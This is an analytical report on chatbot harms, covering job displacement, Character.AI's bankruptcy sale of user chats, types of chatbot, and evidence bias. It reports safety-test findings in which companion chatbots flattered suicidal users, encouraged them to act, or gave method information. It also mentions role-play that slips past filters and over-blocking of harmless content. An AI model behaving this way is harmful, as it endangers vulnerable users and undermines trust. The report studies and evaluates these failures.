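Companies sell chatbots as replacements for staff. Ghosh and colleagues quote the Indian start-up LimeChat, which tells customers that "once you hire a LimeChat agent, you never have to hire again" and aims to replace more than 80% of customer service agents. They also cite a projection that the outsourcing industry in the Philippines will lose almost 90% of its workforce to AI. Neither the sales pitch nor the forecast shows how many people have lost their jobs.

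The harm to customers comes when nobody is left who can overrule the chatbot. If a bank's chatbot wrongly refuses a refund, a customer who can get a clerk to reverse the decision loses only an afternoon. But if the bank has dismissed its clerks, the refusal is final in practice, even if the rules still allow an appeal. Researchers could find out whether this has happened by comparing staffing levels, waiting times and the share of appeals that succeed before and after the bank introduced the chatbot.

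Another harm, the loss of expertise, develops more slowly. Ghosh and colleagues argue that chatbots take over the routine drafting and summarising through which junior lawyers, journalists and programmers used to learn their trade. An employer may save money for years before noticing that it has too few experienced people to check the chatbot's work.

### Lost visits to publishers and public knowledge sites

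A reader who gets a full answer from a chatbot has little reason to visit the site the answer came from. A newspaper may then sell less advertising and fewer subscriptions, and a volunteer-written encyclopaedia may attract fewer new contributors. If they publish less, people who never use chatbots have less to read, and chatbots have less new material to draw on.

Search engines answer some questions directly, but they usually list sources too. Chatbots mostly give a single reply, sometimes with missing or wrong sources, so even a reader who looks for the original might not find it.

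The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because public data is lacking, as Çetin and colleagues describe. Newspapers were also losing readers and advertisers long before 2022, so a fall in visits since then is weak evidence that chatbots caused it. A better test would compare visits to pages on questions that chatbots answer well, such as how to convert a recipe to metric units, with visits to pages on questions they answer badly. If chatbots were responsible, visits to the first group should have fallen faster.

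### Responsibility divided among several firms

A single harmful conversation can involve a user who wrote the character, a company that runs the app, another that supplies the model and a third that hosts it. Each can blame the others, and responsibility may then fall on the person with the least control, often the user. Ghosh and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" to describe this.

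Claimants have sued several parties at once. Sewell Setzer's mother sued Google as well as Character.AI, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Character.AI's two founders alongside the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits.

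These cases show that some claimants can still find a defendant to sue, but they do not yet establish who is responsible for what. The Setzer case was settled before a final ruling on the merits, so the next family must argue the same questions again.

### What chatbots add to the harms of AI in general

Ghosh and colleagues connect many of these complaints in one argument. Popular chatbots give a single confident answer, hide how they produced it and are very easy to use, so people trust them too readily. Employers then come to expect chatbot use, and sometimes reward staff for how much they use AI rather than for better work. Investors put more money into chatbots and the data centres that run them, specialised tools become harder to find, and people rely on chatbots even more.

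The table below, from their paper, shows how strongly nine kinds of harm are associated with five classes of AI system, with the paper's symbols put into words.

| Harm | AI in general | Large language models | Chatbots of any design | Chatbots built on large language models | Task-specific AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skills | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| False information | Partial | Strong | Largely none | Strong | Partial |
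| Loss of agency | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Largely none |
| Relational and social harm | Largely none | Partial | Partial | Strong | Largely none |
| Deepfakes and intimate images | Largely none | Strong | Largely none | Strong | Largely none |
| Economic and labour harm | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Concentrated power and lock-in | Strong | Partial | Largely none | Strong | Partial |
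| Environmental harm | Strong | Strong | Largely none | Strong | Partial |
| Difficulty of checking or contesting | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |

Ghosh and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement and give no rating method. Some entries are odd. For example, they rate deepfakes as largely irrelevant to AI in general, although image generators are a form of AI.

Ghosh and colleagues emphasise that chatbots built on large language models are the only class rated strongly for every harm in their table. But only two harms, loss of agency and relational harm, are rated strongly for those chatbots alone. The categories closest to structural harm (labour, concentrated power and the environment) are rated just as strongly for AI in general. Based on these ratings, removing the chat interface would leave much of the structural problem in place.

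It is hard to tell how much of the harm from data centres' energy use is due to chatbots. Ghosh and colleagues cite an estimate that American data centres caused $6.7 billion in public health costs in 2023, which may reach $20 billion by 2028. Chatbots cause only part of these costs, because data centres also stream films and store photographs, and the paper does not estimate how large that part is. The paper also says that American energy consumption increased ninefold in 2024, which cannot be right as written.

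Some labour harms are more closely connected to chatbots. The paper describes workers in Kenya, Uganda and India who earned $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. Their distress is an individual harm that ChatGPT helped to cause, while the weak protection for such workers already existed and OpenAI used it. The evidence on call centres fits the paper's scope less well, because Ghosh and colleagues say they exclude customer service bots but then use one, LimeChat, to show how chatbots displace workers.

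### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt.

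*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Character.AI's own filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal costs. Heavy use did not make the company profitable. It had 12 million monthly users who typically spent two hours a day on the platform, according to a government filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

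In the same filing, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that a Character.AI chatbot told users it would not share their conversations without permission. State attorneys general say the company had promised never to sell users' data, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. By their count, the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

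The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company that was one day old when Character.AI selected it. The judge insisted on knowing who was behind the bidder, and it turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

Character.AI and the buyer signed a contract on 16 November that depended on a court order letting users' chats be transferred without anyone's further consent. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and that the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for afterwards. The general law would still apply to the new owner, but the contract would give users no extra protection.

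Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million, over three times its opening offer. Character.AI promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive any under-18 accounts or associated data. This addresses only part of the attorneys general's objection, because they had also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. The buyer could still receive a model trained on children's chats, even without the chats themselves. The promise might also not protect children who had given a false age, unless Character.AI had identified them.

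Injured users are in a weaker position. Several families had already settled, but other lawsuits and official investigations remained. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The November contract required a finding that the buyer was not liable for users' earlier conversations. Anyone with an unsettled claim would then normally have to compete with the old company's other creditors for whatever it had left.

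Character.ai's bankruptcy sale may not leave much money. The bid for the platform included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims. These amounts total $44.7 million, which is less than the company's reported debt even before lawyers' fees, although the buyer may take over some of that debt.

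Adult users have the most to gain from the sale. The company kept the service running and said these users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, which matters to people attached to a companion. Figueroa mentions a group of women in China who suffered psychological distress when a popular "boyfriend app" closed abruptly in 2023. Blocking the sale to protect users' privacy could therefore hurt some of them. Asking each adult before moving their chats would better protect both their privacy and their access to their companions.

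In early December the court had not yet approved the sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December. The rule that lets companies sell assets free of claims is much older than chatbots. The new danger is that an archive of intimate conversations, and models trained on them, could pass to an owner with no liability for what happened before the sale and few added duties after it. If the judge attached strong privacy duties to the sale and dealt with the models too, much of this structural harm would not occur.

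### Can "structural" cover any complaint?

A sceptic could object that companies have always pursued profit, replaced workers and looked for cheap labour, and that the term "structural harm" lets anyone who dislikes capitalism or technology blame chatbots for all of this. Ghosh and colleagues' paper is open to this objection because its topics range from students' thinking skills to Santiago's water supply.

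The category of structural harm is useful only if some claims of structural harm can be shown to be wrong. Anyone making such a claim should be able to name the market, institution or rule that changed, say roughly when it changed, and show that it would have changed less without chatbots. They should also say what evidence would count against the claim.

| Claimed harm | Evidence that it is absent |
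|---|---|
| Advertising makes chatbots more manipulative | Replies are no more flattering or harder to leave on accounts with advertising than on comparable accounts without it |
| Training on chats spreads harmful behaviour | Otherwise identical models trained with and without users' chats produce harmful replies equally often |
| Firms depend on a few suppliers | Most firms can change models quickly and cheaply, and users notice little disruption |
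| Chatbots remove human help | Callers reach a person as quickly as before, and as many appeals succeed |
| Chatbots starve publishers of readers | Visits fall no faster for topics that chatbots answer well than for other topics |
| Divided responsibility blocks remedies | People with similar injuries win redress as often against several firms as against one |

A finding of no difference could settle any of these questions only if it came from a large, well-designed study, because a small study can miss a real difference.

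Ghosh and colleagues' larger claim is that money flowing into chatbots makes alternatives harder to find. This would be wrong if specialised tools kept gaining users and investment while chatbots grew. Their paper offers a little evidence of this. They praise Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents that users upload, and Anthropic's Claude Design, which lets people edit a design directly. Both tools come from companies whose main AI products are chatbots.

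### Wider access to advice and services

Chatbots can also change lasting arrangements for the better. Ghosh and colleagues accept that conversation helps some people with disabilities, language learners and people who struggle with ordinary computer interfaces. They also cite research suggesting that carefully designed mental health chatbots can widen access to basic support. Goutbeek concludes that the effects of AI companions depend heavily on their design. A chatbot could also make it easier to object, for example by helping a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer to write a formal complaint.

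A change that widens access for most people can remove it for others. Suppose 10,000 people a week want advice on benefits, but the agency's telephone staff can take only 6,000 calls. The agency replaces the telephone line with an accurate chatbot that 8,500 of the 10,000 can use, so 2,500 more people get advice each week. The other 1,500 now get none, including about 900 who would have got through by telephone, assuming everyone had the same chance.

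The agency could avoid this harm without giving up the chatbot. If it kept a quarter of its telephone staff, they could take calls from all 1,500.

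## Kinds of chatbot and how they reach users

A benefits agency's advice chatbot and a romantic companion app can run on the same language model. They differ in their intended purpose, how people reach them and which company can fix a fault. A classification of harms has to work for both.

### General-purpose assistants, companions and persona platforms

McGlynn and colleagues sort chatbots by purpose into three types. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude answers questions and helps with tasks on almost any subject. A companion such as Replika simulates a continuing relationship with one user. A persona platform such as Character.AI also lets users write and share their own characters.

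How easily people notice a chatbot's faults depends partly on its type. An assistant that agrees with a hateful remark is plainly doing its job badly, but a companion that does so can seem like a supportive friend. McGlynn and colleagues argue that this makes sycophancy harder to identify and correct in companions. On a persona platform, a user can write an abuser and a victim into a character from the start. The model then plays that part throughout the conversation, so a filter that looks for a single dangerous request may find nothing to block.

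Companions can also harm people who have never used one. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) analyzed 30 companion apps screen by screen. According to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*, 14 of the apps let users upload a picture of a real person as the basis for a companion, three accepted a voice recording, and nine could generate explicit images. The researchers also found almost 150 advertisements on Meta's platforms for avatars that look like "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't". Because they uploaded screenshots rather than photographs of people, their work shows what the apps permit but doesn't measure how many people have found a sexual imitation of themselves.

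The types often overlap, both in how people use chatbots and in what companies build. McGlynn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role-play made up more than 12% of queries. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) records that xAI added companion characters to its Grok iPhone app in July 2025. When Brigham and colleagues chose their sample that autumn, Grok met their definition of a companion app on iPhone but not on Android.

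### Chatbots that do not fit these types

McGlynn and colleagues sort chatbots into three types and exclude customer-service bots and voice assistants. Government advice bots, therapy bots, tutors, talking toys and bots that imitate dead people also fit these types poorly. These products matter for a general classification because people often meet them without choosing to use a chatbot.

Customer-service bots have produced at least one clear case of harm. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about discounts for bereaved travellers. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a French law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, cite the case when comparing companion chatbots with other kinds. The loss was small, and unlike most people harmed by a chatbot, the passenger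 had the wrong advice in writing and a single company to pursue.

The nearest case for therapy bots concerns a persona rather than a product built for treatment. In May 2026, according to JCOTS, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI over "Emilie", a character that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. The claim is about practising medicine without a licence and does not establish that Emilie injured anyone. Counting such personas as therapy bots would hide the more favourable evidence on purpose-built products. JCOTS cites a 2026 study in which models trained for mental health support handled crises significantly better than general-purpose ones. It also cites a study in which a chatbot trained for treatment reduced depression and anxiety after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three.

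A product's name can also mislead. The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) defines AI companions as digital personas that simulate meaningful social relationships. It also mentions British government plans to pilot a "GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion", which seems closer to the benefits chatbot than to Replika.

This report has no evidence about government bots, tutors, toys, voice assistants or imitations of the dead that is comparable to the Air Canada ruling. A tutoring bot could teach the same mistake to thousands of pupils, and a widow could lose an imitation of her husband when the company behind it closes. These risks still need to be investigated.

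JCOTS found that most of the recent chatbot bills in American states exempt a wide range of products, including customer-service bots, smart speakers and video game characters. California added exemptions for smart speakers and video games at the request of industry representatives. Many of the same bills require companies to report safety figures and incidents, so exempting a product removes a possible source of evidence about its safety.

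### How one model becomes different products

Two chatbots built on the same model can respond differently to the same message. For example, a bank and a companion start-up might both pay for access to one model. The bank instructs it to discuss only accounts and cards, deletes each conversation and has staff who read complaints. The start-up instructs it to be affectionate, stores what users reveal and has it send the first message each morning. A customer who types "I can't go on" might get a helpline number from the bank's chatbot and an hour of sympathy from the start-up's.

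Instructions can loosen a developer's rules as well as tighten them. McGlynn and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT forbid gratuitous abuse "unless explicitly instructed to do so". The exception has ordinary uses, such as writing a villain's lines, but McGlynn and colleagues question whether someone could invoke it through role-play.

Filters also differ, and a firm that builds on another company's model may use weaker ones than the developer's, or none. Memory makes a user feel known, but it also stores personal details, and the SciencesPo clinic and BEUC doubt that users can validly consent to everything a company might infer from those details. A persona can make a chatbot seem like a trusted friend or partner, and McGlynn and colleagues argue that approval from such a figure can make a harmful idea seem more legitimate than the same words in a search result.

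Two people using the same app can get different chatbots. JCOTS reports that OpenAI estimates from users' behaviour whether they are under 18, and gives a restricted version to those it identifies as minors. Google blocks its chatbot from simulating intimacy with minors, and Character.AI runs minors' accounts on a separate, more cautious model. A researcher who tests an adult account therefore learns little about what a child would see, unless the age check fails. Common Sense Media still rates all three companies' chatbots as a high or unacceptable risk.

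### Whose app it is

McGlynn and colleagues distinguish three delivery contexts, or ways a chatbot reaches its users. With a standalone product such as the ChatGPT app, one company trains the model, runs the service and can see the conversations. The company may monitor them badly, but a regulator knows which company to ask about them.

An embedded chatbot is built into another platform, as My AI is in Snapchat. Two sets of rules apply to it, and a user with a complaint may not know whether the model or the platform's instructions caused the problem.

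Embedding a chatbot in another service can also make it more dangerous. Inside X, Grok can search a named woman's public posts and pictures, which may reveal her workplace and routine. Its user can then publish the result to an audience on the same site, which a standalone image generator does not provide. McGlynn and colleagues cite an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that people used Grok to generate and share about 3 million abusive images, mostly of women and girls, in ten days around the start of 2026.

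In the third context, which McGlynn and colleagues call third-party or distributed, other firms or private individuals run the model. The developer's rules may formally apply, but enforcing them depends on monitoring.

### Characters that move between programs

Some characters are not tied to one app. A character card is a small file that describes a persona's personality, way of speaking and relationship to the user. Someone can write a card on one site and post it on a forum, and a stranger can then download it and load it into a different program. That program can use any compatible model, including an open-weight one running on the stranger's own computer.

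Four parties contribute to such a conversation, and none of them controls it. The card's writer may be anonymous. The operators of the site that hosted the card never see how people use it. The program's author supplied little more than a window to type in, and the model's developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. People who have saved the card keep it even if the site deletes it. When the model runs on a home computer, no company holds a record that a regulator or researcher could request.

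The scale is hard to measure for the same reason. McGlynn and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, identified more than ten thousand sexualised chatbot personas presented as minors across this kind of scattered infrastructure. Nobody knows how many conversations people had with these personas.

Even when responsibility is divided, a site that hosts cards is responsible for what it chooses to promote. McGlynn and colleagues found that Chub AI offers tags such as "rape" and "incest" to people creating characters, and they argue that English obscenity law could already apply to some cards. Local models also have an advantage for ordinary users, because a conversation that stays on someone's own computer cannot be sold when a chatbot company goes bankrupt.

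### How many companion apps there are

The number of companion apps is commonly given as 16 in 2022 and at least 337 by July 2025. Brigham and colleagues found 489 in October 2025. They searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend" and got 881 listings. They kept apps that advertised a lasting character, free conversation and generative AI, dropped those whose characters mainly performed tasks, and counted apps listed in both stores only once.

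The number of apps has clearly grown, but the difference between 337 and 489 may be due as much to counting rules as to new products. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), which evaluates five apps in depth, began with a list of just over 130. The list combined apps from an earlier survey with results from a search of the British and Irish versions of Google's store in November 2025, only a month after Brigham and colleagues' search. Apps also come and go quickly, and 31 of the 881 listings had disappeared by the time the researchers classified them.

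None of these figures covers the whole market. Brigham and colleagues left out websites and general-purpose assistants, and no app store lists character cards. Counting apps also gives a product with a few hundred users the same weight as Linky AI, which has more than 10 million downloads from Google's store, according to Indicator. ChatGPT, by comparison, has more than 1 billion users.

### A crisis test of six products

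*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed comparison of companions and assistants. It tested how chatbots respond to people who are thinking about suicide. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body.

The researchers invented six users, from a girl of 13 to a widow of 68, whose circumstances drew on research into suicides in Singapore. Each user had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. A language model played the user in 20-turn conversations with the public version of each product. Character.AI was tested as three characters (a best friend, a bully and a therapist) that all ran on the same model, giving eight configurations across the six products. The researchers ran ten conversations for every combination of configuration,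 user and version, for a total of 960 conversations (8 × 6 × 2 × 10).

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then scored the transcripts turn by turn. It rated how serious the user's risk was and whether the chatbot had recognised it. It also gave red flags for nine harmful behaviours, ranging from taking the place of human contact to giving information about methods, and green flags for seven protective ones. One reply could receive several flags, and a kind remark did not cancel a red flag. Liao and colleagues called a conversation "high-intensity" if it contained at least five red flags.

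| Configuration | High-intensity conversations | Average red flags, suicidal thoughts | Average red flags, explicit plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 12 | 18 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 11 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9 | 15 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 2 | 2 |

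The averages in the table are rounded sums of the paper's figures for each type of red flag. Liao and colleagues place the companion apps and Grok in a high-harm tier, Gemini in the middle, and GPT-5.5 and Claude in a clearly safer tier. Even these two received at least one red flag in nearly half of their conversations.

The products differed most when the user had a suicide plan. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did better at this stage than with users who only had suicidal thoughts, while Grok and the companion apps did worse. In 170 of 240 companion conversations at this stage, the app glorified or normalised suicide, encouraged the user towards it or gave harmful information about methods. In one, the widow told Replika that she was about to act, and Replika wished her a peaceful night. The companion apps referred users to crisis help in 17.9% of conversations at this stage, compared with 96.7% for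 the general-purpose assistants.

Grok recognised the user's risk in 85% of its conversations, but that did not keep its responses safe. It received five or more red flags in nearly the same share of conversations. In one conversation, it described a wish to die as honest and offered to be there at three in the morning.

Among the three Character.AI characters, a kinder persona changed the type of harmful reply without making the conversation safer. With users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the bully received an average of 4.6 flags for shaming the user, the therapist about one and the best friend almost none. But when the user had a plan, the best friend had the highest total number of flags of any configuration, because it more often validated harmful beliefs and encouraged the user to act on them.

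### How far to trust the crisis test

No real users took part, so the results measure risk rather than harm. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model. Six outside experts mostly agreed with the definitions of the flags, but they did not check whether GPT-5.4 had applied those definitions correctly to the transcripts. The large gaps between products are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

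Counting red flags also gives equal weight to very different failures. Three-quarters of GPT-5.5's flags with users who had no plan were for taking the place of human contact, and none were for discussing methods. Its flags differ from Replika's in severity as well as number.

Liao and colleagues report an average of 15.1 red flags per conversation for companion apps and 5.0 for general-purpose assistants. But three of the four companion configurations were Character.AI, and the assistants' average falls to about 3 without Grok. The paper calls the harm from companions "structural", although its data cannot show whether the failures came from training, instructions or product design.

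JCOTS describes an earlier study, from 2025, that tested more products and had similar results. The study presented 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants with simulated teenage emergencies, including suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. The general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and the companions 22.2% of the time. The poor results are therefore unlikely to be specific to Character.AI and Replika.

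The SciencesPo clinic and BEUC judged Replika less harshly. They tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI with profiles of vulnerable users, and concluded that Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependency. Replika may have changed between the tests. Or its safeguards may catch a blunt request but fail over 20 turns of sympathetic conversation, which would make short tests a poor way to assess companion chatbots.

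### Should the law treat companions separately?

JCOTS concludes that it isn't useful for policymakers to distinguish companion chatbots from other chatbots that people use for companionship. It cites a 2025 survey of British teenagers in which ChatGPT was the most popular "companion", and a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship.

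These figures matter even if companions are much more dangerous per conversation. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in crisis, 50 turn to a companion and 950 to a general assistant. If 78% of companion replies and 20% of assistant replies are inappropriate, roughly as in the 2025 test, 39 people get a bad reply from a companion and 190 get one from an assistant. A law that covered only companions would miss most of these bad replies.

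Consumer groups answer that a company that sells a relationship should meet a higher standard. The SciencesPo clinic and BEUC argue that memory, emotional mirroring, human-like design and constant availability work together in companions to create attachment, and they want stricter duties for the most immersive products. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) similarly distinguishes tools from products designed as substitutes for human relationships, and notes that Character.AI once advertised "AI that feels alive". JCOTS itself accepts that companions carry heightened risks.

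Legislators have tried both approaches. New York and California passed laws in 2025 that target companion chatbots, and the proposed federal GUARD Act would ban minors from using them. In Virginia, a House bill covered chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions and keeping up personal dialogue. A Senate bill covered almost any conversational AI whose operator had at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, which would have exempted small companion apps however dangerous they were.

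The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge argues that Britain's Online Safety Act focuses on removing content and protecting children, and neglects designs that make users believe a chatbot cares about them. The school finds similar gaps in the EU's AI Act, which legislators wrote with more traditional uses of AI in mind.

The crisis test partly supports both sides. The companion apps did badly, which supports closer scrutiny of them. But Grok did about as badly as Replika, and a law that relied on the companion label might cover Grok on one phone and not on another. The test is also evidence against blaming the underlying technology alone, since GPT-5.5 and Grok are both large language models but had very different results.

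Rules based on features would avoid much of this trouble. They could require any chatbot that holds open-ended conversations to handle a crisis properly, and place further duties on any that offers romance or sends unprompted messages. JCOTS proposes a similar approach, which would cover all AI chatbots except those with proven safeguards or built-in limits, such as no memory between conversations.

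Somebody would then have to inspect the features, and JCOTS admits that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to do so. A label is easier to check, because an official can read it in an app store. Labels could still help regulators decide which products to inspect first, as long as the legal duties do not depend on them.

### Evidence for each kind of chatbot

Most of the evidence concerns individual harm from the three types that McGlynn and colleagues describe. In the table below, "harm" means that researchers, courts or users have documented a setback to somebody. "Risk" means that the evidence is limited to tests, experiments or a plausible mechanism. A dash means that the studies and cases discussed so far show neither for that combination, not that the product is safe. The benefits chatbot was hypothetical, so it does not count as evidence about government bots.

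| Kind of chatbot | Individual | Societal | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistants | Harm: delusional spirals, fake sexual images | Risk: political persuasion, wrong voting advice | Risk: fewer visits to publishers, dependence on a few suppliers |
| Companions | Harm: distress when an app closed | Risk: abuse seems normal, people withdraw from communities | – |
| Persona platforms | Harm: signs of harm in donated conversations | Risk: role-play makes violence seem normal | Risk: sale of intimate chats and the models trained on them |
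| Customer-service bots | Harm: wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot | – | Risk: no staff left to correct errors |
| Purpose-built therapy bots | – | – | – |
| Government advice bots | – | – | – |
| Tutors and talking toys | – | – | – |
| Voice assistants | – | – | – |
| Bots that imitate the dead | – | – | – |

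## Why well-known chatbots dominate the evidence

Researchers have studied ChatGPT, Character.AI and Replika many times, but have hardly looked at tutoring bots, talking toys or most of the hundreds of small companion apps. This doesn't show that the well-known products do most of the harm. A harm becomes evidence only if someone notices it, links it to a chatbot and reports it, and a journalist, court, database or researcher then takes it up. Nearly every one of these steps is more likely to happen if the chatbot is famous. This produces selection bias, meaning that the cases people study differ systematically from the cases that exist.

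### How a harm becomes known

Suppose two men stop taking their medication after weeks of encouragement from a chatbot, and both become seriously ill. One used ChatGPT, and the other talked to a character called Maya on a companion app with 50,000 users.

Their families first have to see the illness as something more than a relapse. The ChatGPT user's family may have read about similar cases, which gives them a reason to look at his phone. Even specialists can miss a harm they aren't looking for. Of the 12 academic studies that McGlynn and colleagues reviewed, six described behaviour that the reviewers regard as violence against women but did not identify it as such. One of the six likened chatbots' behaviour to toxic human relationships, while McGlynn and colleagues saw signs of domestic abuse in it. They call this "epistemic invisibility", meaning that people overlook a harm because they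 have no concept for it.

The families then have to connect the illness with a chatbot. One family finds ChatGPT on the phone and knows what it is, while the other finds affectionate messages from Maya and may think she is a girlfriend. Even if they work out that Maya is a chatbot, the app may not show which model it runs on, so nobody can link the case to similar ones in other apps. Some people probably also say "ChatGPT" when they mean any chatbot, so OpenAI's product may be blamed for harm that other chatbots caused.

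A family that wants to report what happened needs somewhere to do it, and popular products have busy forums where a complaint attracts replies from people with the same problem. Rowe and colleagues found 8,477 Reddit posts about grief over an AI companion that had disappeared or changed. More than half came from three forums, two about ChatGPT and one about Character.AI. The number of posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. If Maya's app closed, its users might grieve just as much, but they would add very few posts to a count like this.

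Journalists can put ChatGPT in a headline without explaining it. *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* (Kaun, 2026) opens with a 16-year-old Finnish boy who stabbed three female classmates in May 2025 after planning the attack in a long conversation with ChatGPT. The attack would have made the news whatever software he had used, but journalists might not have named an obscure app.

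Lawsuits tend to target well-known companies for a different reason. Suing is expensive, and lawyers hesitate to sue a company that has no money or can't be found. Once a case has begun, a company's fame does less to increase the available evidence, because a large company can afford to settle before a court examines it.

Incident databases reproduce much of this imbalance because they rely heavily on the news. Rowe and colleagues give the sizes of two of the main ones, both of which cover all kinds of AI. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to collect incidents from news outlets around the world and has more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, has more than 1,600 reports, which contributors submit from news, industry and academic sources. The tenfold difference probably reflects how the databases collect cases more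 than how much harm AI does. If no news outlet reports the case of the man who talked to Maya, it cannot enter the OECD's monitor, and it can enter the other database only if a contributor learns of it some other way.

### What researchers choose to study

Some researchers choose to test the biggest products. Kaun describes a test in which the Centre for Countering Digital Hate asked ten of the most popular chatbots to help a teenager plan a violent attack, and eight of them helped. Slides on the website of Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Commission initiative, describe the same products as "the ten biggest AI chatbots". Starting with the big products is sensible because most teenagers use them, but the test doesn't show how smaller chatbots would have behaved.

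A literature review by McGlynn and colleagues looked for research on chatbots and violence against women, using seven academic databases and ordinary search engines, until the end of January 2026. Of the 2,345 studies that their first search found, only 12 academic ones were relevant, along with four reports from organisations such as UNESCO. Half of the 12 were about Replika, all with data from 2023 or earlier, while three covered ChatGPT, two Gemini and one Character.AI.

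Amidu, in *The Role of AI Chatbots in Facilitating Online Harm*, reviewed a wider range of harms, including disinformation, fraud and cyberattacks. Amidu found 4,722 records in six databases and, after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers and following up citations, included 71 studies from 2020 to 2025. Only 13 were from before 2023. Researchers studied OpenAI's models most, although Amidu does not give a count. Amidu attributes this to OpenAI's large market share and to how easily researchers can access its models. Replika appeared in only four studies. The studies' most common weakness was a narrow choice of chatbots or models, and several tested only one.

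Replika thus accounts for half of the academic studies in one review and less than 6% of those in the other. The main reason is probably the subject, since researchers are more likely to study a companion app for sexual harassment than for cyberattacks. The search terms may also have mattered. McGlynn and colleagues searched for Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT by name, along with general terms such as "chatbot" and "AI companion". Amidu searched for "chatbot" and close variants but not for "companion", and so may have missed some work on Replika. Amidu's terms included no product names, yet OpenAI's models still appeared most often, so the concentration on them is not just a result of how reviewers search.

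Replika's users leave a lot of public data, which may help explain why researchers keep studying it even though it has far fewer users than ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues used screenshots from its largest forum, and Amidu lists two studies of companion chatbots that relied entirely on reviews in Google's app store. Amidu warns that such reviews may over-represent people with extreme opinions. Researchers would have even less to work with for a small app with 40 reviews and no forum.

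Companies' own documents have a similar effect. McGlynn and colleagues based their analysis of design choices on publicly available policies and technical documents, and wrote case studies of ChatGPT, Grok, Character.AI and Replika. They could question an exception in OpenAI's rules on abusive content only because OpenAI publishes those rules. A company that publishes nothing avoids this kind of criticism, unless researchers treat the lack of documents as a finding. McGlynn and colleagues did this with Character.AI, for which they found no public document on how the model itself should behave in abusive role-play.

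### What people post about on Reddit

Collecting what users write themselves avoids relying on newspapers and researchers' preferences. Rowe and colleagues did this on the largest scale so far, using a Gemini model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from 1,000 forums. The model flagged 575,000 posts about harm from AI of any kind, including chatbots, delivery apps' pay systems and robot vacuum cleaners. It then drew up a classification from these posts, with 12 categories and 47 subcategories, and assigned each post to one or more of them. The analysis cost about $3,500 in computing.

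| Category | Posts | Share of flagged posts | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | 45% | Minor annoyances |
| Errors and made-up facts | 94,005 | 16% | Ignoring instructions |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | 14% | Anxiety about AI |
| Technical failures | 80,345 | 14% | Bugs and crashes |
| Moderation and lack of redress | 77,704 | 14% | Blocking of harmless content |
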